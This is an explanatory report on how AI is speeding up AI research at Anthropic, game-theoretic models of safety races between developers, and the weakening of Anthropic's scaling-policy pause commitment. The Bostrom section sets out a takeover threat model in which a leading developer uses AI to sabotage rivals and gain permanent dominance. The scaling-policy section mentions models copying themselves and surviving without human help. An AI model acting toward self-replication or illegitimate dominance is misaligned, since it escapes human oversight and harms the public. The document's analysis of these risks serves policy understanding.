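METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would still have moved 1.2 times as fast as before.

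Causes other than AI doing AI research probably contributed more to the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had sped up on three of four measures and linked this to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Part of a company's acceleration may therefore come from a method that its rivals also use.

Anthropic staff gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In Tadepalli's formula, a twelvefold increase in research labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast, well above what METR found. METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence because they came from quick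 polls on the company's chat system, and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could get done, though others at METR disagree. A researcher who spends half the day coding and now codes eight times as fast finishes the same work only 1.8 times as fast overall.

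### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose how far they depended on missing material, but readers have to trust its judgement of the evidence they can't see.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the cuts. He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He may well be right, but secrecy that slows the most dangerous research can also make it harder for competitors to catch up, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose a particular cut serves.

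METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the public version understated how much progress was speeding up, KSL reports.

METR said its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The estimate could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the review and it had little confidence in this finding.

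METR studied only one company over a short period, which is the larger limitation when judging whether a lead would be permanent. The pace may have doubled once because coding agents became useful, and could now stay at the new level. The faster growth in the table would require the pace to keep rising as the models improve.

OpenAI may be speeding up as much as Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected Anthropic to gain more because its best internal models were more useful for engineering. A reader replied that OpenAI's public models seemed better at difficult engineering problems. If two developers double their pace at the same time, a follower that was six months behind is then three months behind.

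### How much of the research Claude leads

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own published measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the figure on internal work records and used Epoch AI's six-step scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest step, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

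The share of research work that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If the index measured working time and Claude did its 26 percent instantly, the other 74 percent would take as long as before, and research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work it shares with people. Anthropic staff similarly told METR that most of the gain came from AI assistance.

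Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in its measure of how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads. No standard method exists, and AI systems help judge the work of other AI systems, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. The result could also change if Anthropic divided its research into tasks differently.

Thezvi quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months makes this plausible, but the remaining tasks may be harder to automate, and they would limit how fast research can go. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people still did the other 10 percent at their old pace, research could go at most ten times as fast until AI could do that 10 percent too.

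### How followers keep up

Rivals have usually copied major advances within months. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, the following January. OpenAI had found a way to greatly improve a model in the later stages of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that o1 was no better than the earlier GPT-4o at predicting text, the skill that pre-training teaches, but scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index, against GPT-4o's 127. Once o1 was public, other developers knew such a gain was possible, even though OpenAI had not published the full method.

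Employees who change jobs also take knowledge with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California generally does not enforce contracts that forbid people from working for a competitor. But automation could reduce this spread of knowledge. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If agents make more of the discoveries, fewer people will understand a method well enough to rebuild it at another company.

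A developer can train on a rival's outputs only if it has access to the rival's model. The rival can prevent this by keeping its best models for internal use, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with some of theirs. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, about twice as far as they are now, if they could not follow them. In the faster-growth example, the leader is at 148 after 18 months, while a follower 13.5 months behind would be at 3.8 and one six months behind would be at 17.

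Open-weight models currently limit how far ahead any developer can get. DeepSeek said its open-weight V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Anyone with enough chips can use such a model for research, including a developer whose own models are worse.

Chips may be more important than the model. Today, a newcomer with little compute can partly compensate by hiring good researchers. But if AI agents replace those researchers, the newcomer's research labour will also depend on how many chips it has. In Tadepalli's formula, a newcomer with an identical model but a tenth as many agents and a tenth of the compute for experiments would progress at 10 percent of the leader's pace, rather than 35 percent. Automation could make a lead in compute harder to overcome, even while knowledge keeps spreading.

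### The case against a runaway

Ege Erdil, a researcher who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, expects full automation to take much longer than most people at the leading labs do. He argues that AI progress depends on large experiments and data from real use as well as clever ideas. A million automated researchers would then spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the gains from adding more researchers would quickly shrink.

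METR's findings count against a strong version of this view, because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training compute. Many people also underestimated how much AI was already helping. Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the formula that Tadepalli used, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

But METR ruled out only an *acceleration* in compute growth. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period, so the review can't show what would happen if AI did more research with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil's argument could still apply at three or five times the old pace, when the backlog of experiments would be much longer.

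A shortage of compute would make a sudden runaway less likely, but it might not help followers, because it would favour whichever developer had the most chips. It would also give chip suppliers more power.

### From a lead to lasting dominance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case that a single developer or country could become dominant. He compared the leader's head start with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the leader is six months ahead and the transition takes ten years, several projects go through it at the same time. If it takes three months, the leader finishes before anyone else begins and might use its advantage to prevent others from ever catching up.

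That last step is essential, because in the two-developer model the follower always arrives six months later. To stay ahead permanently, the leader has to use those months to gain a lasting advantage. It might sabotage its rivals' computers, buy most of the available chips, or persuade its government to restrict everyone else. A country might gain military superiority and use it to stop a rival's programme.

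A developer would need more than good software to make its lead permanent. Chip factories take years to build, and even an extremely capable AI would need people, machines and permits to build them faster. ASML, TSMC and the cloud companies could refuse to supply a developer that tried to dominate them. A rival country with nuclear weapons could still threaten to retaliate long after falling behind in AI. These obstacles make permanent dominance within a few months unlikely, though they would weaken if AI could run factories and weapons with little human help.

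Dominance could also come gradually, through the economy. Korinek and Vipra warn that concentrated economic power could turn into political power. Large companies already lobby governments and pay for campaigns, but a developer whose models did much of a country's work would have other kinds of influence too. A government that ran its tax system and defence on one company's models would find it hard to punish that company. Workers could lose much of their power to strike if AI could replace them, and the state might depend on the developer for much of its revenue.

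This kind of power could arise without recursive self-improvement, and even without a single winner. Three developers with similar models and the same political interests could lobby together for rules that keep a fourth out.

Governments can still reverse such a position while they have independent courts and officials who can work without the leader's systems. They could tax the leader's profits, break up the company, or make it license its technology, as the American government did with AT&T in 1956. They could also pay for computing centres that other developers can use, or buy services from several suppliers so that none becomes indispensable. They would first need to know how large the lead is, and thezvi supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for what it removed from METR's report.

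Competition cases have been far too slow to stop a developer whose AI speeds up its own research. The US government sued Google over search in 2020, and six years later rivals were still waiting for the data that the court had ordered Google to share. A developer whose capability doubled every six months would become about 4,000 times as capable over those six years.

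## Mathematical models of the race between developers

The example of two developers six months apart treated each one's speed as fixed. But a developer decides how fast to move and how much to spend on safety, and its best decision depends on what its rivals do. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this decision, which they usually solve by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own. The probabilities of disaster in these models follow from assumed numbers, so they are poor forecasts. The models are more useful for working out when competition makes development more dangerous, though their results differ.

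### A race to build the first AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe n teams that race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

score = c − s

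The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster. The number e measures hostility between the teams, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops all precautions gains only one point, while capabilities can differ by up to ten. If µ is 0.5, a team without precautions beats any completely safe team, however capable the safe team is.

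Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. The gain and the loss balance when:

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

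If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent. This is because a team's carelessness harms it only if it wins, which is less likely with five teams, while the advantage of a slightly higher score stays the same.

The teams behave differently if they know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2. The second team would prefer that roughly 20 percent chance of success to certain defeat, so the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3. The second team could then overtake only by giving up any chance of a safe AI. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a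 narrow lead is very dangerous.

The table gives the probability of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams, more hostility between them and more information all raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information surprising, and it has exceptions. If capability matters little and the teams are not very hostile, the race can be safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own.

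Extra teams can also lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take most of the risks, and with many teams the winner is rarely weak. If µ is 6 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states that race to use a dangerous military technology. They find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. A leader that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, while two states that learn they are level have more reason to rush.

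Sharing the prize can make the race safer. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, µ is 1, and the winner takes everything. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25, since it has a 50% chance of winning and half of all wins end in disaster. If the winner must give the loser a third of the prize, both teams choose complete safety and each can expect 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* develops this idea into an agreement that firms would sign before anyone has a clear lead. Under Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, such an agreement can in theory guarantee full safety and make every firm better off. Firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

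In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race happens only once, and only the first AI matters. Today's developers release new models every few months, see roughly what their rivals can do, and can change course. The model fits best if a single breakthrough would decide the outcome.

### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited money and compute between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

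A simplified example shows why. Suppose N equal firms share $12 billion. Each spends a fraction f of its money on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, its AI is safe with probability 1 − f, and it earns money only if it wins with a safe AI. The best choice for each firm is then:

f = (N − 1) / (2N − 1)

When two firms compete, each spends a third of its money on speed, for a combined $4 billion, and the winner's AI has a 33 percent chance of being unsafe. When four firms compete, each spends three-sevenths, for a combined $5.1 billion, and the chance rises to 43 percent. Each of the four firms wins half as often, so its expected loss from being careless falls by half, while its gain from extra speed falls by only a quarter.

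Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose a safe AGI would be worth $10 billion to the winner, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $30 billion. If the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent, the winner's expected loss is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10, or $6 billion. But if a rival wins with an equally risky AI, the firm's expected loss is 0.4 × 30, or $12 billion, so it keeps racing even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

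With these payoffs, winning has a negative value once the risk exceeds 25 percent. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more firms mean more risk, so winning has a negative value above a critical number of firms. An article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, suggests this helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while building the technology as fast as they can. The race also gives companies a selfish reason to support regulation, since rules that slow everyone could leave all of them better off.

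Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can do more safety work alongside their research, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with two or three developers and safer in a market with ten. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see benefits in a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to slow down.

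### A model in which two rivals are the worst case

Polborn (2025), one of these economists, had earlier reached nearly the opposite result about the number of firms. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how much to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if any player goes past a danger point that nobody knows in advance. A player with recklessness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α for all players. The exponent α sets how decisive a small advantage is.

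Suppose a catastrophe costs each player 1, losing costs nothing, and winning is worth W. When all players are equally reckless, each one's incentive to go slightly further is proportional to:

α × (N − 1) × W / (N × (N + W))

If α is 1 and W is 0.5, this equals 0.10 with two players, 0.083 with four and 0.043 with ten. In a crowded field, a slight advantage makes little difference to a player's chance of winning, but any player that goes further than the others raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including itself, whoever wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a careless team causes a disaster only if it wins, so each added team reduces the risk a team takes by being careless.

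Two players are the worst case only if the prize is worth less to them than a catastrophe would cost (W below 1). If W is 5, three or four players have more incentive to be reckless than two do. Assuming W is below 1 seems reasonable when the catastrophe is human extinction, but it may not hold for a company that could go bankrupt and start again.

Polborn also finds, less reassuringly, that the player that values winning most sets the level of recklessness, because a more cautious player that held back would lose strength without making anyone safer. If α is high enough, all players drop every restriction, even if they value winning very little.

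### The price of a month's delay

Gan asks how much faster labs develop AI when they compete than they would if a common rule set the same pace for all. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

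A month's delay gives safety researchers more time, and in Gan's main example this cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8 percent. But it also means another month of running models that are already dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only increase the risk.

Gan calls the net benefit V, the value of a month. It is measured in cumulative hazard H, which adds up the danger over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent. If V is 1 percent, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.01. A competing lab accepts the delay only if:

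V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of labs, which is 3 in the main example.
- r is the discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Gan uses 0.25 percent, or 3 percent a year.
- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
- π is the share of the labs' combined value that only the winner gets. Gan uses one half.

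To see where the condition comes from, suppose each lab will be worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the winner will get another $300 billion. The total is $600 billion, half of it the prize, and each lab can expect $200 billion. If one lab delays for a month:

1. It gets its payoff later, which costs it 0.25 percent of $200 billion, or $0.5 billion.
2. Its chance of winning falls from 33.3 percent by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. With a prize of $300 billion, this costs it $5 billion.
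3. The total cost is $5.5 billion, or 2.75 percent of what it expected. To make the delay worthwhile, the hazard for the whole industry has to fall by at least 2.75 percent.
4. The lab causes only a third of that hazard, so its own delay lowers the industry's hazard by V/3. V therefore has to be at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 percent.

The lab needs V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, and multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition. Of the 8.25 percent (about 8.3), 0.25 comes from discounting, 7.5 from the contest for the prize, and 0.50 from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

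Under a common rule, all the labs delay together, so no lab's chance of winning changes and the industry gets the whole reduction in hazard. The labs lose only from discounting, so they accept another month of delay whenever V is at least 0.25 percent. Without the rule, a competing lab requires a benefit 33 times as large.

Gan's main results are:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
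|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Competing labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so labs that spend only 0.06 percent of theirs on research still finish. After 69 months, they have almost 3,000 times as much compute as at the start.

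### What Gan assumes and what Gan finds

The figures for three competing labs are inputs to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that competing labs use half their compute for research. Gan then chooses the value of κ that makes this split the best choice for each lab. The model calculates how strong the contest must be to explain such a fast race, and how much slower the same labs would go under a common rule. It does not show that competition produces a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

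If the assumed risk is 25 percent instead, a competing lab accepts a month's delay when V is at least 1.7 percent, about seven times the minimum under the common rule. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. Competition still speeds the labs up, but the potential loss is much smaller.

If the assumed risk is below about 11.8 percent, the model no longer fits a race in which labs spend half their compute on research. At a risk of 10 percent, V would be only 0.63 percent at that speed. Three labs would slow down only if V were at least 0.75 percent, even without a prize for arriving first, so they would go faster than Gan assumes. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not cover a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous, but they show that the result depends heavily on a number that experts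 dispute.

Gan's common rule is also the best one for the labs rather than for the public. It doesn't account for the benefits patients or customers would lose if better AI came four years later, or for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

### The contest and the shared danger

Competing labs go too fast because they want the prize and because they ignore the danger they create for each other. How much each reason matters depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the reward for speed first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the 69-percentage-point gap between the race and the common rule.

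If Gan instead starts by making each lab count all the danger it creates, the probability of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because each reason strengthens the other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of its danger demands three times the benefit before it gives up any private gain, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. With an assumed risk of 25 percent, the contest's average share is 44 percent, so the shared danger matters slightly more.

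Requiring more safety work would reduce the risk much less than also limiting labs' speed. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, labs would respond by devoting all of the remaining 75 percent to capability research. The risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but not speed, would not slow the race.

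### Publishing everything or slowing down alone

Gan finds that if every lab published each advance in capability immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. They would all work from the same discoveries, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring forward everyone's models and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so a lab deciding whether to speed up would weigh the whole danger against the whole gain in time.

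This result is surprising because published research usually helps others move faster. It holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that waits three months before publishing has a three-month head start, and if labs keep research secret, they are competing again. Published discoveries would also reach foreign developers, which Gan leaves out. If all labs had the same model, price competition could leave them too little money to pay for the research.

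One lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The share is similar for a milder limit. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

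Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a lab that commits to caution, because in their model its rivals slow down in response. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, the others can either slow down or speed up. They slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and Gan's main example is exactly at this threshold. A lab that slows down to set an example therefore can't be sure that others will follow.

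### Rivals that can watch and respond

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm's speed can be anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the best model stays within what safety researchers can handle. Beyond that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

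A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. If λ measures the danger of racing ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep to a safe pace forever.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or keep to the safe pace.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, the firms can keep to the safe pace, and racing all the time no longer makes sense for either.

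Suppose g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1. The lower boundary is the extra profit growth both firms get if they race together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the danger is smaller than this, they prefer to race. The upper boundary is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up more, since its capability grows more slowly while its rival's keeps growing.

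Between the boundaries, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they can keep to the safe pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up, and if each can see what the other is doing.

A developer's best model may stay secret for months, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's already do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it. During the delay, a firm can race without its rival noticing, and by the time the rival responds, the firm has a lasting lead. Once the delay exceeds a certain length, the threat of retaliation no longer deters racing, and the firms can't sustain the safe pace.

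With the values above, a λ of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay is about 0.6 units of time. In one unit, a firm that races while its rival pauses would multiply its profit by about 7.4. If that took a year, the firms could hide their models for about seven months before the threat stopped working. The example assumes extremely impatient firms, so it illustrates the formula better than it predicts the real limit.

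Secrecy matters most at intermediate levels of danger. If the danger is low, firms race even when they can see everything their rivals have built. If it is high enough, each firm keeps to the safe pace however long its rival's models stay hidden, because racing is too risky for the firm itself. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that at intermediate levels, outside evaluators such as METR could help by tracking what firms have built but not yet deployed.

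This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose only once and cannot retaliate, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Developers that meet repeatedly can use the same knowledge to enforce restraint.

Real people may also respond to rivals less calmly than these firms do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of players chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Players often chose the unsafe option, even when their private risk could reach 90 percent. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. This pattern is more striking because unsafe development was faster, so one might expect careful players to be the ones behind. Players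 were also more likely to keep choosing the unsafe option after both had chosen it, so a race could be hard to stop once it began.

### When competition rewards safety or patience

The models so far concern catastrophes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies ordinary accidents, such as a travel company's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, and finds that competition can make companies safer. One provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms build products with it. Each firm's cost per sale is:

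cost = a + b / D^β

Here D is the amount of data used to train the model to behave safely, b sets how expensive accidents are, β sets how quickly extra data reduces their cost, and a is the remaining cost. If β is one half, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

Suppose two travel companies sell similar trips and each earns $32 million. With suitable numbers in Tsoy's formulas, one of them could cut its cost per sale by a fifth through safety training, which would raise its profit to $57 million and lower its rival's to $24 million. The first company would pay up to $25 million for this training, although the two companies' combined profit would rise by only $17 million. Taking business from rivals therefore gives it a reason to spend more on safety than the industry as a whole would choose, whereas in Gan's model the same motive makes labs rush.

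The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it cannot recover the full benefit to its customers through fees. Suppose $7 million of safety work would save five customers $2 million each, but the provider could recover only half of those savings through higher fees. It would not do the work, because it would recover only $5 million, even though its customers would save $10 million. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but that a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

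Tsoy's results explicitly do not cover catastrophic risk. They also depend on firms suffering for their accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. For example, a chatbot's bad advice is usually discovered, and customers can blame the company that gave it.

Competition can make firms deploy AI too late as well as too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms deploy too early when the first to do so gains a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself.

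Economic theory usually advises a company to wait and learn more when it can postpone an investment and the future is very uncertain. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) points out that the United States and China are doing the opposite with AGI. Waiting is much less attractive if a rival could develop it first.

### What decides whether more competition means more risk

A new competitor's effect on total safety spending depends on whether it brings its own resources. In the $12 billion example, four firms spend less on safety in total than two do, because they split the same $12 billion. If each firm had $6 billion of its own, two firms would spend $8 billion on safety in total and four would spend $13.7 billion. The winner's AI would still be riskier with four firms, unless the others shared what they had learned about safety. Chips are scarce in the short run, so new developers partly compete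 for a fixed supply, but investors have also brought in a great deal of new money.

The total risk also depends on whether each developer adds its own danger. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 19 percent with two developers and 34 percent with four, even if competition makes none of them less careful. When Gan assumes a fixed amount of danger per lab, the pressure to race is greatest with three labs and falls slightly with a fourth, but the total risk still rises. A merger could therefore reduce the risk by leaving fewer developers that could cause a catastrophe, provided the merged company is no more careless than the separate ones were.

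Liability could make a lab take into account the harm it does to others. If each lab in Gan's model had to pay for all the danger it created for its rivals, it would accept a month's delay when V was at least 2.75 percent, instead of 8.25 percent. In this case, the probability of catastrophe falls to 33 percent. But a catastrophe in this model leaves every lab worthless, so the labs would have to pay in advance, for example through compulsory insurance priced according to their precautions.

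Customers could also weaken the race if they cared less about which lab was first. In Gan's model, halving the value of a head start would reduce the share of compute that labs spend on capability research from 50 to 8 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent. Business customers have already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic despite OpenAI's early lead, so being first may matter less than many developers believe. But customers who switch to the most capable model still reward speed. They could reward safety only if they were able to assess it. A travel company can count its chatbot's mistakes, but it cannot check whether a lab could control a far more capable, unreleased model.

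## Safety commitments under competitive pressure

Customers who can't check a lab's precautions have to rely on its promises. The leading developers have published many such promises, and several have become commercially difficult to keep. How the companies then behaved is a fairly direct test of whether rivalry weakens safety, although nobody can observe what they would have done without rivals.

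### The pause that Anthropic promised

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a plan for models that could cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of, say, a biological attack, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them.

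Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It designed the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the test would trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, but Anthropic would test the model again by 396 units, well before it became dangerous. If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training.

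Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but ordinary commercial competition was not on that scale. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy and stressed that Anthropic was acting unilaterally.

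Anthropic could always withdraw the promise, because its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that now elects most of the board. It made smaller changes first. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold margin, which it said nobody could measure reliably. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. But the version in force until February 2026 still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

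### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a complete rewrite. The main differences from the 2023 text are:

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| If rivals' models are already dangerous | No excuse for Anthropic's own models | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and the Trust approve |
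| Future safeguards | Define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Publish safety goals, which Anthropic can revise |
| Reporting | Publish test results where possible | Publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

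Neither promise covers the competitive situation that worries people most, a close race in which one rival is careless. Both require clear or strong evidence about what rivals have built and how they protect it. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information, and developers now keep their best models secret for months.

These definitions may matter soon. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to reach the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI is automating research, with further acceleration likely. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is near this threshold, but too uncertain to show that Anthropic has crossed it. Even if it has, Anthropic would not have to delay while OpenAI was close behind with weaker safeguards.

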